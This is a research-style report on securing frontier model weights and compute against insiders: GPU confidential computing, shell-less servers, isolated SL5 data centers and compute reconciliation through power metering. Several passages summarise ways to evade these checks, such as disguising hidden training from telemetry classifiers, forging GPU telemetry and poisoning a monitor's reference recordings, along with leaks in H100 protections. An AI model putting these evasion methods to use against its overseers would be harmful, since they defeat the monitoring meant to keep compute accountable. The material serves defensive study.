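NVIDIA's GPU protection is easy to use, since existing applications run without changes, but difficult to examine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper from IBM and Ohio State University, that public documents barely describe the GPU's security processors and that most of the relevant software is closed. The researchers had to piece together the design from patents, talks, forum posts and messages they intercepted between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

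One of their experiments tested the firewall that restricts the host's access to an H100's control registers, the small storage locations that configure the chip. They read about 4.2 million positions with the firewall off and then on. Turning it on cut the share that returned a nonzero value from 7.94 percent to 0.02 percent, but still left 1,042 positions readable. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these were harmless.

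They also traced six routes by which data moves between the processor and the GPU. The commands were mostly encrypted, but on several routes some of the accompanying control information was not. Somebody who controls the host could use it to follow part of what the GPU is doing and, in some cases, might interfere with the order of operations. The duration of large transfers also revealed something about their size. None of these weaknesses exposed a model's weights, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

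The researchers could not confirm by observation that the weights are encrypted during the transfer in step 7. Weights and prompts travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, and its main parts are closed source. The researchers marked the security of that route as unknown, and their account of the transfer is based on how they understand NVIDIA's design to work.

Attestation doesn't remove this dependence on the manufacturer. It uses certificates and reference fingerprints issued by NVIDIA to show that a GPU is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA approved. A developer who no longer has to trust the cloud provider's staff still has to trust the people at NVIDIA who write and sign the firmware, and their counterparts at Intel or AMD.

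### Servers without an administrator's shell

Encrypting memory keeps the host's administrators out, but the company that runs the service could still build itself a login to the protected environment, usually a shell, which is a command line that lets an engineer run any command on the machine. Some companies have removed the shell. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta run production AI services meant to keep users' data from the company hosting the service.

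Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. When Apple announced the system in 2024, it said it had left remote shells and interactive debugging tools out of the servers' software. Engineers diagnosing a fault get only the logs and measurements that Apple defined in advance. Apple publishes the software, and a user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they run a published version. An Apple administrator who wanted a shell would have to get a modified version into the public record, where outside researchers could find it.

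Google took a similar approach with its Gemini models. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that nobody can open a shell on the servers and that staff can't reach users' data even in a "break glass" emergency. This is stricter than Google's general production system, where engineers can get emergency access if they leave a record.

Google's servers also check one another before exchanging data, but against reference values that Google keeps internally. An outside auditor reviewed the design, and Google publishes fingerprints of the programs it runs. Google had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, but planned to do so in a later release. Until then, users depend on Google and its auditor to confirm that the servers run programs matching the fingerprints.

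Both systems are meant to protect users' requests. Google's commitment does not cover Gemini's weights, which its staff may be able to access in storage or during training. The method could still help protect weights, because an engineer without shell access to a serving machine can't copy them from its memory.

AI developers can apply the same restriction to their own staff on rented machines. In September 2025, AWS (2025) introduced attestation for its virtual machines, including those with GPUs and Amazon's AI chips. Customers could already configure a machine to lock out their own administrators, but they could not verify that a given machine had that configuration. A key service can now withhold the weights from any machine that allows an administrator to log in.

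### Hardware support and use in 2026

Frontier models need many accelerators at once, which early GPU protection supported poorly. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would need at least 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could use only one at a time in protected mode. According to Jang, NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, added the ability to encrypt traffic between GPUs.

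NVIDIA says Vera Rubin, the generation after that, extends confidential computing to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the system encrypts data on every connection inside the rack. NVIDIA lists the rack as in full production. On paper, rack-wide encryption removes an important obstacle to protecting the largest models. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, so their findings are not evidence for or against the newer design.

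Cloud services lag behind what the chips support. At Google's 2026 cloud conference, NVIDIA announced a preview of what it called the first confidential Blackwell GPUs in the cloud. Google Cloud's notes list the configuration with a single GPU, which is only enough for smaller models.

Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing in October 2025, according to a Google representative cited by Jang. The representative said that more customer demand might lead Google to schedule it. Google describes the TPU servers in Private AI Compute as a "hardened" platform with properties comparable to a typical TEE, which is a weaker claim than saying they have one. Yet in May 2024 Google DeepMind had listed TPUs with confidential computing among the measures for its highest security level.

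AWSInsider (2024) reported that Amazon planned for its second-generation Trainium chips to support an end-to-end encrypted flow of data. Jang later found no public documentation showing that Trainium encrypts its memory on the chip. The H100 lacks this feature too, so its absence alone wouldn't set Trainium apart. It matters more that the H100 itself blocks the host, proves its identity and encrypts its traffic, while a developer on Trainium relies on Nitro for the equivalent protections.

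The slowdown from encryption depends on how the software uses the machine. Encryption slows transfers between the processor and the GPU, but the arithmetic inside an H100 uses unencrypted memory. A model that fits in GPU memory needs to be transferred only once, so steady use should slow down less than a workload that keeps moving data back and forth. NVIDIA says customers don't have to compromise on performance. Gu and colleagues cite half a dozen papers on the performance of protected GPUs, several of which propose ways to speed them up, so the slowdown is evidently large enough in some cases to be worth reducing.

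The Canadian company Cohere has made the clearest statement of any AI developer. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported in September that Cohere had begun serving its models inside TEEs at no extra charge. Cohere states in its *Security Model* that neither its staff nor the cloud provider can read customers' prompts and replies, and acknowledges that some of the vendors' firmware can't be inspected. Kerner found it unclear whether the system verifies each request or only checks the machine when it starts. Cohere's promise concerns customers' data. The cloud provider should also be unable to read the weights inside the TEE, but Cohere doesn't claim that its own staff can't reach them elsewhere.

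Google has a stronger reason to protect weights when it installs Gemini in customers' own data centers, where Google doesn't control the building. NVIDIA said in 2026 that this service was in preview on Blackwell GPUs, with confidential computing to keep prompts and fine-tuning data from the infrastructure's operators. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* adds that model owners can use confidential computing to guard against unauthorized access and tampering. Of these services, this one comes closest to a frontier developer relying on encryption to keep its weights from whoever runs the machine.

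There is less evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI called for confidential computing on accelerators in May 2024, and Anthropic helped write the 2025 design, but *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* only guesses that the two companies are building such systems. Anthropic's models run on Amazon's Mantle, which uses attestation for the parts that handle weights, so at least some copies of Claude already have a version of this protection. That doesn't show how Anthropic protects the copies that run elsewhere.

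## The view that only purpose-built data centers are enough

Encryption can keep ordinary administrators from reading the weights, but the developer still depends on the chip vendors' firmware and on whoever controls the keys, and a technician may attack the hardware. Some security researchers conclude that no amount of added protection makes an ordinary data center safe enough for the most dangerous models. An ordinary site runs many kinds of software, connects to outside networks and needs many people to run it. Any component may have a flaw and any worker may be dishonest, and each new control adds another component and more people to maintain it.

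These researchers would rather remove components and people. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, argued in 2025 that more complex systems give attackers more to attack. She thought reaching SL5, RAND's level for resisting the most capable states, would take radically simpler systems. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer and Young likewise found that combining general-purpose machines with security controls has "limited upside".

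### What RAND would build

The secure inference data center that RAND proposed in August 2026 would only run trained models and would aim for SL5. RAND says proven technologies are enough to build one today, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young had described a similar approach in March. They began with the losses a site has to prevent and sketched a generic data center. They then cut every step and feature it could do without, defined how the remaining parts must behave, and repeated the process. They came to think of the data center as a kind of factory. The table lists their five main decisions, and the last column contains inferences about what each would mean for infrastructure insiders.

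| Design question | Decision | Likely effect on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent service that tolerates delay | Fewer urgent repairs that justify emergency access |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No remote administration |
| Hardware | Custom, with a special purpose | Fewer spare ports and management functions to misuse |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Harder to bring in an altered part |
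| People | Minimal presence on site | Fewer people who can touch a machine |

The first decision deals with a weakness in Microsoft's and Google's cloud controls, which let engineers skip the customer's approval during an outage. A site whose users can wait has less need for that exception.

RAND's design divides the site into strictly separated partitions, so that breaking into one doesn't open the others. Data passes between them through data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is a length of optical fiber with only a light source at the sending end and only a sensor at the receiving end. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) applies the same principle to an isolated AI terminal, which can receive data but has no return path to any outside network. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but an administrator can change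 its rules in software, whereas someone would have to enter the room and replace the equipment to reverse a diode.

The drawback is that the receiver can't confirm that a message arrived or request a missing piece. Ordinary internet connections rely on such replies. Without them, the sender has to repeat the data or add error-correcting codes.

A diode also doesn't check what passes through it. An inference site needs an outgoing link to send its answers, and a compromised machine inside could try to send the weights through that link in small pieces. RAND therefore adds formally verified protocols for traffic between partitions. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its specification, like the proof Amazon produced for part of Nitro. Here a proof could show that a gateway lets through only messages of a permitted form and length, but not that the specification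 covers every way data could leave the building.

Proofs like this are much easier for small parts that do one thing, which is a practical reason RAND emphasizes minimal, purpose-built features. RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit" because designers start with the site's purpose and work down to the electronics.

### One request in, one answer out

A site with these parts might handle a request as follows. The sequence is inferred from the components that RAND lists, and a real site could differ.

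1. A user at an approved terminal writes a request. A program in the outermost partition checks who the user is and records the request.
2. A gateway converts the request to a fixed format and rejects anything too long or malformed.
3. The request crosses an inbound diode into the partition that holds the model.
4. The accelerators compute an answer. The weights stay in that partition.
5. A second gateway checks the answer's format and size.
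6. The answer crosses an outbound diode to another partition, which delivers it to the user.

A technician inside such a site could still switch machines off, damage them or try to leave with a drive. Diodes would not stop someone from carrying the weights out, since a large model fits on one drive. The site would have to rely on encrypted drives, searches at the exit and a second person in the room. Visits would be rare, so an unusual one would stand out.

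A storage administrator would have little to do at a purpose-built inference site with fixed software and no remote login. But someone has to prepare the weights elsewhere and bring them in, so a storage administrator at the training site could still copy them, however well the inference site protects its own copy.

A firmware engineer could hide a malicious function in a component before the site installs it. The function could corrupt answers, stop the machine, or try to leak weights through the outgoing gateway, but it couldn't open a connection of its own. Because the site can't be updated remotely, nobody could push a malicious update to it that way, but the operators also couldn't quickly repair an honest mistake in the firmware.

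The design protects less against secret use of the model by people who are allowed to send requests. The answers they receive are small and look like any others. If senior insiders control the terminals and the request log, a site with very few staff also has very few people who might notice misuse. Another outbound diode could help by sending a copy of each log entry to an independent body, whose records the insiders couldn't edit.

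### Extending the idea to training

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design protects trained models, so it covers inference but not training, where engineers constantly change the code.

The SL5 Task Force has attempted the harder case in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The first draft, published in March, covers training, fine-tuning and inference. The task force assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

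The draft puts all of this work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. The network contains smaller "Weight Enclaves", which hold the weights and every system that needs to read them. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Researchers have more freedom in the rest of the network, where they can run unreviewed experiments on confined machines. They could work from an office in San Francisco if it met the same physical standard and had an encrypted link to the data center.

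The draft's main protection against copying is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit holds even if attackers control all the software inside and nobody notices them. The draft lets each developer choose the rate. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so copying them out would take 18 days at one megabyte per second and almost five years at 10 kilobytes per second. The slower rate allows only about 2,500 tokens of text per second, enough for perhaps 50 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each. That might suit a small group of researchers or intelligence analysts, but a public chatbot would need far more.

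Thiergart and colleagues note that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It therefore does little to protect the ideas behind a model, which Thiergart says can amount to a couple of lines of code. It also does little to prevent secret use, since a few pages of text may be enough for that.

The draft's building requirements borrow from the rules for rooms where US agencies handle intelligence secrets. These rooms normally have no windows. The draft bans wireless devices and requires interlocking double doors at every entrance. Because equipment can leak information through its electromagnetic emissions, the draft also requires shielding for the racks that hold the weights. The shielding must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

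Anyone below the highest of five vetting tiers, including vendors' repair staff, needs an escort from that tier to enter, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve operations on the weights. These rules are much stricter than Microsoft's digital escort arrangement, but an escort still has to understand the work to recognize sabotage.

The draft also calls for accelerators that resist physical tampering and can shut out the host machine without relying on its processor. Current products fall short, according to the draft. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, depends on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate its memory and verify code. Chipmakers have to design such features in from the start, which takes years. RAND is more optimistic about building now, perhaps because a site that only runs fixed software can rely more on its partitions and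 diodes.

Even an air gap does not guarantee security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among attack routes, along with leaked emissions and direct physical access. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a capable state.

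### Who backs these proposals

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the taskforce as a nonprofit project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data center operators, chip providers and national security leaders. The March draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but states that this doesn't imply their endorsement. The taskforce wants labs to have the option of Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

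The US government had no finished standard of this kind by July 2026. Its AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and Guo and Tomlinson (2026) took a first step in a NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. They found a lack of established standards and practices for these sites, and ranked firmware tampering among the most significant threats. Their draft offers basic recommendations for the computing environment but leaves the building, the staff and the supply chain to a companion effort, so it doesn't yet address much of what makes a purpose-built site different. It does mention limiting the rate of data entering and leaving some high-security sites, as the SL5 draft would.

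NIST (2026) also included the SL5 draft in the program of a workshop on AI data center security, next to a talk on a RAND standard for the less demanding SL3.

Other groups agree that existing standards are inadequate but don't necessarily want a new kind of building. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found in February 2026 that the most common standards were not designed for AI training, and recommended adding requirements to a proven baseline. The SL5 draft does this by supplementing NIST's general catalog of security controls. IAPS also called for a standard after consulting 21 security experts.

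A cheaper possibility is to modify existing sites and tolerate very slow leaks. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explores this as a way to check that countries keep to agreements about AI. The approach might also slow the theft of weights, but it was not designed to stop a dishonest administrator.

### The cost to research

Supporters of isolated sites acknowledge the drawbacks. Thiergart said that the strict division of information common in US government programs would make AI researchers prohibitively unproductive, that security clearances take too long, and that leading engineers don't want to move to the desert to be near a data center. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found similar drawbacks to protecting research ideas, including limits on remote work, travel and communication.

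Large training runs are also hard to confine to a sealed building. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the biggest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, which makes it hard to keep technicians out. They also describe how Microsoft connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber to train one model across them. The SL5 draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and proposes moving large amounts of data on encrypted drives instead. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule.

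The best public evidence on how demanding this approach is comes from Anthropic, an AI developer that has tried part of it. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, included a mock secure research environment. On May 5, 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September to work on a broad set of smaller security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

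By October 19 Anthropic had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices and studied which systems would take longest to adapt to an air gap. It ran workloads in these environments to test how much they would reduce productivity, but did not include a figure in its update. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. Anthropic said it had focused on other work instead of comparable physical security, though it added separate goals for physical and platform security the same day.

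The prototypes can therefore show how isolation affects software work, but they reveal little about how well a real site would protect against a technician. They may understate the burden on researchers, who would also have to deal with escorts, vetting and shielded rooms at a real SL5 site.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before the Task Force expects SL5 to be available. On that schedule, improving ordinary systems now could protect more models than a building that opens in 2029. The Task Force replies that nobody can add shielded buildings and new chip features at short notice, so waiting until the need is obvious would rule them out. It also expects more of a model's value to come from automated research inside the company. If so, the model would serve fewer outside users and fewer people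 might need to work in the protected rooms, which would make isolation less of a burden.

Both sides see a case for isolating inference first. Anthropic said in October that it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon, and RAND's design covers only inference. A developer that does this still has to protect the copies of the model on its training clusters, where more engineers need access and the software changes every day.

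## The view that compute use should be checked against approved jobs

Until isolated data centers exist, many people will have access to the machines beneath a developer's software. Supporters of compute reconciliation accept that some of this access will remain and try to make its misuse detectable. Running a large model always uses accelerators and power, so a company that knows how much of each its approved jobs need can look for use beyond that amount.

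Much of the research behind this idea concerns international agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "compute accounting", in which an inspector measures how much computing a country's data centers did and checks that declared uses explain nearly all of it. Inside a company, the list of approved jobs takes the place of the declaration. A company looking for a few dishonest employees has an easier task than the inspector, who must assume that everyone at the site may be part of the deception. The company's task becomes about as hard as the inspector's if the dishonest employees are senior enough to direct everyone else.

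### The energy account

Over any period, the readings of a power meter should fit this equation:

metered energy = expected energy of approved jobs + idle draw + cooling and losses + residual

The first term comes from the job list and from measurements of similar jobs. Idle draw is what machines use when switched on but not working. Cooling and losses include fans, pumps and the energy that power supplies turn into heat. The residual is whatever remains, and somebody has to explain it. A hot day or a faulty meter could cause it, but a large residual on machines with no approved job suggests someone is using them.

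Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators that each draw 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.2 kilowatts when idle. Approved jobs occupy 9,900 of them, and someone secretly uses the 100 that should be idle. This adds 80 kilowatts to a load of about 10 megawatts, or less than 1 percent. If the estimate for the whole site can be wrong by 2 percent, or 200 kilowatts, the increase is too small to reveal the secret job.

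A meter on each rack makes the same job obvious. A rack of 72 idle accelerators should draw 14.4 kilowatts, but with the secret job running it draws 72 kilowatts.

An insider who knew about the rack meters could instead use one accelerator in each of 100 busy racks. Each rack would then draw 72 kilowatts rather than the expected 71.2, a difference of 1.1 percent, which is again within the error. But a large model split across accelerators needs fast links between them. Scattering it over 100 racks would slow it down and send its traffic across the wider network, where counters could record it.

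Meters on smaller units would leave less room for this. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the equipment that distributes power to each server. Metering every chip would be more precise, but it may require redesigning servers to put a measuring part between each chip and its power supply.

### Who could change the records

Power is one of several records worth comparing. The table lists the main ones, and its last column is inferred from who usually runs each system.

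| Record | What it shows | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Which jobs ran, where and for whom | Orchestration administrators, or a manager who approves a job under a false description |
| GPU telemetry | Each accelerator's utilization, memory use, temperature and power | Host administrators and firmware engineers |
| Rack meter | Power drawn by a rack or server | Facilities staff, or a technician who adds an unmetered cable |
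| Site meter | Power drawn by the building | The power company, or facilities staff with an unmetered generator |
| Network counters | How much data each machine sent, and when | Network administrators |

A host administrator can start a job without using the scheduler, which keeps the job out of the scheduler's log, and may also be able to make the GPU look idle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that software under an operator's control could invent telemetry or replay readings from an approved job. Many BMCs also report a server's power draw, but whoever controls the BMC may control that reading too.

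A meter clamped around the power cable doesn't have this weakness, because its readings never pass through the host. To falsify them, an administrator would need physical access to the meter or help from the people who run it. A basic external meter is therefore more useful than detailed telemetry from a machine the administrator controls, provided the readings go to someone outside the administrator's team.

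Renting machines already provides some of this separation. The compute provider has the meters and the developer has the list of approved jobs, so a dishonest employee at either company would have trouble falsifying both. Baker and colleagues note that the industry normally bills by the chip-hour, which gives the developer another record to compare. But the bill is little help if the developer rents a fixed cluster and pays the same whether or not the chips are busy. A developer that runs its own data center holds every record, so an outside party would need a copy of the readings.

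The meters need protection as well. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident packaging, cameras, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Inspectors could also check whether the power readings are plausible given the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

### How much work a meter can miss

Energy use is an imprecise measure of computation. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may use anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its capacity, depending on the hardware, the job and how well engineers have written the code. The job list can also understate the amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that training software often repeats calculations to save memory. An operator might honestly report a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5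 × 10^25.

One remedy is to count chip-hours and assume a level of efficiency for approved jobs, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. For example, a job of 10^24 operations on chips that can each do 10^15 a second needs about 694,000 chip-hours at 40 percent efficiency and about 556,000 at 50 percent. The difference would keep 100 accelerators busy for 58 days. If the company assumes 40 percent and the engineers achieve 50, someone could use that time for an unapproved job. The opposite error would lead the company to investigate engineers who had done nothing wrong.

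Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out the largest hidden job that even a perfect power meter could miss. Their operator is dishonest and controls the approved job as well as the hidden one. The operator runs the approved job as cheaply as possible, while the inspector has to allow for an honest job that uses as much energy as possible. The hidden job can use up the difference:

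hidden operations ≤ (approved operations × range of energy per approved operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden job also has to fit into the time the approved job leaves free, so the limit on hidden work is zero on a fully occupied machine, however uncertain the energy figures are.

The researchers measured these quantities on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. A 16-bit operation took 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A hidden 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51 picojoules. An idle card drew 63 to 96 watts, depending partly on how recently it had been working.

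In the worst case, with the approved job using 42 percent of the machine, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the researchers measured capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. A real operator might not reach this figure, which assumes that all the best conditions for cheating occur at once. Dishonest runs that the researchers built to use the same total energy as honest ones hid work equal to between 0.19 and 0.41 of a machine's capacity.

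More information about the jobs lowers the limit considerably. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Largest hidden job, as a share of the machine's capacity |
|---|---|
| The approved job's number format | 1.16 |
| The approved job's energy use, from running it again | 0.34 |
| The hidden job is like one of two realistic model workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
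| The machine was loaded and working throughout | 0.059 |

The improvement in the second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy each operation takes. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method ready for use by an outside inspector to confirm that speed. Without it, rerunning the job leaves the limit at about 1.

These figures are for one type of GPU and are based on energy readings from the chip's own counter, which the researchers trusted for the experiment. The figures are probably too pessimistic for many infrastructure insiders. A hypervisor engineer can't easily rewrite someone else's training run to use less energy, so the run should draw about as much power as usual. The worst case applies to a senior insider who controls both the approved job and the secret one.

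Idle machines are easier to check because they have no approved job whose energy use is uncertain. The first part of the formula therefore drops out, and the measurements imply that a realistic hidden model could use only about 5 percent of an idle machine's capacity without being noticed.

### Recognizing a job from its power use

Changes in a machine's power draw can reveal what kind of work it is doing. Inference only runs data forward through a model. Training also works backward to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights.

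Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary GPU telemetry is enough to tell when a GPU is being used for training. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, was 98.2 percent accurate at judging whether a GPU was training.

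They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and teaching the classifier to catch them. In the last round, they designed disguises with full knowledge of how the classifier worked. After further training, the classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of disguises of this kind that it had not seen. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that was spread over several GPUs.

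False alarms could be a bigger problem in daily use. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of recordings that contained no training. At that rate, a company with 10,000 accelerators doing approved inference would have about 300 flagged at any moment. The company could set a stricter threshold for flagging, but the classifier would then miss more actual training.

The classifier also relies on telemetry that hasn't been forged. This is reasonable to assume when a customer rents a GPU and has no control over the host. Rahman and Tajdari say the classifier works against someone who operates the hardware only if the hardware prevents that person from forging the readings. Many infrastructure insiders are in the operator's position.

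Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this dependence by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. They took 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, sampling 10 million times a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. The weight update was the easiest moment to recognize, since power briefly dips then because the chip is mostly waiting for memory.

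They also recorded four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. For three of them, a classifier trained on the other disguises but not the one being tested caught at least 99 percent of attempts. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the weights. The classifier caught 48 to 88 percent of these attempts, and detection rose to at least 98 percent when the researchers added a rule based on the dip in power.

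Both classifiers were built to recognize training, but reconciliation has to establish whether a machine is doing its approved job, and an unapproved job could also be inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, came closer to this by fitting a monitor only to recordings of approved work on an H200, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor raised an alarm for anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within approved inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It also raised an alarm almost continuously when the GPU ran non-AI work.

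Whoever makes the reference recordings can defeat this monitor. If an insider runs training during the recording, the monitor may learn to accept it. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed the best-disguised run. It also raised fewer false alarms than before, so nothing looked wrong. Leaving out an approved job is easier to notice, because the monitor raises constant alarms whenever that job runs. Kimpson recommends testing such monitors with known unapproved work that closely resembles approved work.

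The recordings also go out of date. In a rough check, a recording from a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. A developer would need recordings from several days, and probably new ones after major software changes, which are frequent at a frontier lab.

Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, tiny by current standards. All the hidden AI work in the experiment was training. Unapproved inference would be harder to recognize on a GPU approved for inference, especially if it used the same model as the approved job.

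In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a single meter on a building's power supply could detect AI training. In a large training run, many GPUs calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. They simulated this rhythm and wrote a program to track it as it drifted. With five minutes of data, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, because slower readings miss the rhythm.

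Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small tests, training with this disguise also needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

This method could expose a company or country that secretly trains a large model, but it offers little protection against an insider with one rack. The hidden run in the simulation accounted for 90 percent of the site's peak AI power. Simulated inference had no steady rhythm, so the method would not detect someone secretly using a finished model.

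### Staff who mined cryptocurrency

Insiders have run unapproved jobs on research supercomputers, often to mine cryptocurrency, which rewards people for doing large amounts of computation. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), a researcher mined Bitcoin at two NSF-funded supercomputing centers where he had valid accounts.

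One weekend, a center noticed unusual activity in a researcher's account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. It cut the connection and considered whether an intruder had taken over the account. The researcher said the activity was part of his research, but he was mining cryptocurrency. The center alerted the other centers, and a second one found mining under his account. His home institution then found that he had also mined Litecoin on its own machines.

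The NSF's inspector general estimated that the Bitcoin mining cost more than $152,000. CoinDesk's *US Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining* (2014) put the value of the bitcoins at only $8,000 to $10,000.

A similar case took place at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. ACS's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty* reports that an IT contractor used the agency's supercomputers to mine about A$9,400 worth of Ethereum and Monero in January and February 2018. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* puts the cost to the agency at A$76,000 or more. The mining was discovered that February, according to CoinDesk's *Ex-Employee at Australian Science Agency Avoids Prison After Mining Crypto on Supercomputers*. Russia arrested a group of nuclear weapons scientists the same month for mining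 on their supercomputers, as Morris (2018) reported in *Russia Arrests Nuclear Scientists Who Used a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin*.

In the NSF case, account and network records exposed the researcher, and power readings played no reported part. This supports comparing several kinds of record rather than relying on meters. The researcher was an authorized user with a plausible explanation, so checking his permissions would not have been enough, and somebody had to find out what his jobs were calculating.

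An insider who secretly uses an AI model may be harder to catch than a cryptocurrency miner. Miners normally connect to an outside network to earn anything, whereas someone who only wants a model's answers can read them inside the company. These cases also don't show how often unapproved jobs go unnoticed, because only the detected ones become public.

### Misuse that barely affects power use

Copying a model's weights requires storage and network traffic but almost no accelerator work. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 21 minutes. A network counter or storage log could record the transfer, but the energy records would look normal.

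A secret job can also be small. One copy of Kimi K3 needs about 20 H100s. In the example above, 20 extra accelerators would add 16 kilowatts, or 0.16 percent of the site's load, and a smaller model might fit on a single server. Rack meters could still reveal either job if it ran on machines that should be idle. Reconciliation works better against ambitious misuse, since insiders who want a model to replace hundreds of skilled workers would probably need to run many copies for weeks.

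Unapproved work inside an approved job is the hardest case. A server that answers customers' questions draws much the same power if an insider adds questions of their own. A researcher with a large compute allowance for experiments could use part of it for something else. Baker and colleagues also worry that an operator could make an approved job more efficient, imitate its usual power pattern and use the time saved for unapproved work.

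Extra work on a busy machine may slow the approved job, and the job's owner could notice. This doesn't help if the owner is the one misusing the machine. Catching that would require an independent reviewer to check the job's code, inputs and results against its stated purpose.

### Checking outputs against known weights

Power readings are a poor way to tell which model produced an answer. A verifier with its own copy of the weights can rerun the prompt and check whether the answer matches. If somebody has replaced or altered the model, some tokens should differ.

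In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of this kind, which it calls inference verification. The prototype runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began digitally signing all of its internal token traffic, which lets recipients confirm where the data came from and that nobody has changed it. The signing had already caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This is encouraging evidence that the approach can run at scale, but the report gave no figures for how well the prototype detects deliberate tampering.

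This check is most useful against an insider who modifies a model that other people rely on. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, says current methods make it technically feasible to prove which version of a model is running. It adds that developers have their own reasons to do this, including protection against insider threats.

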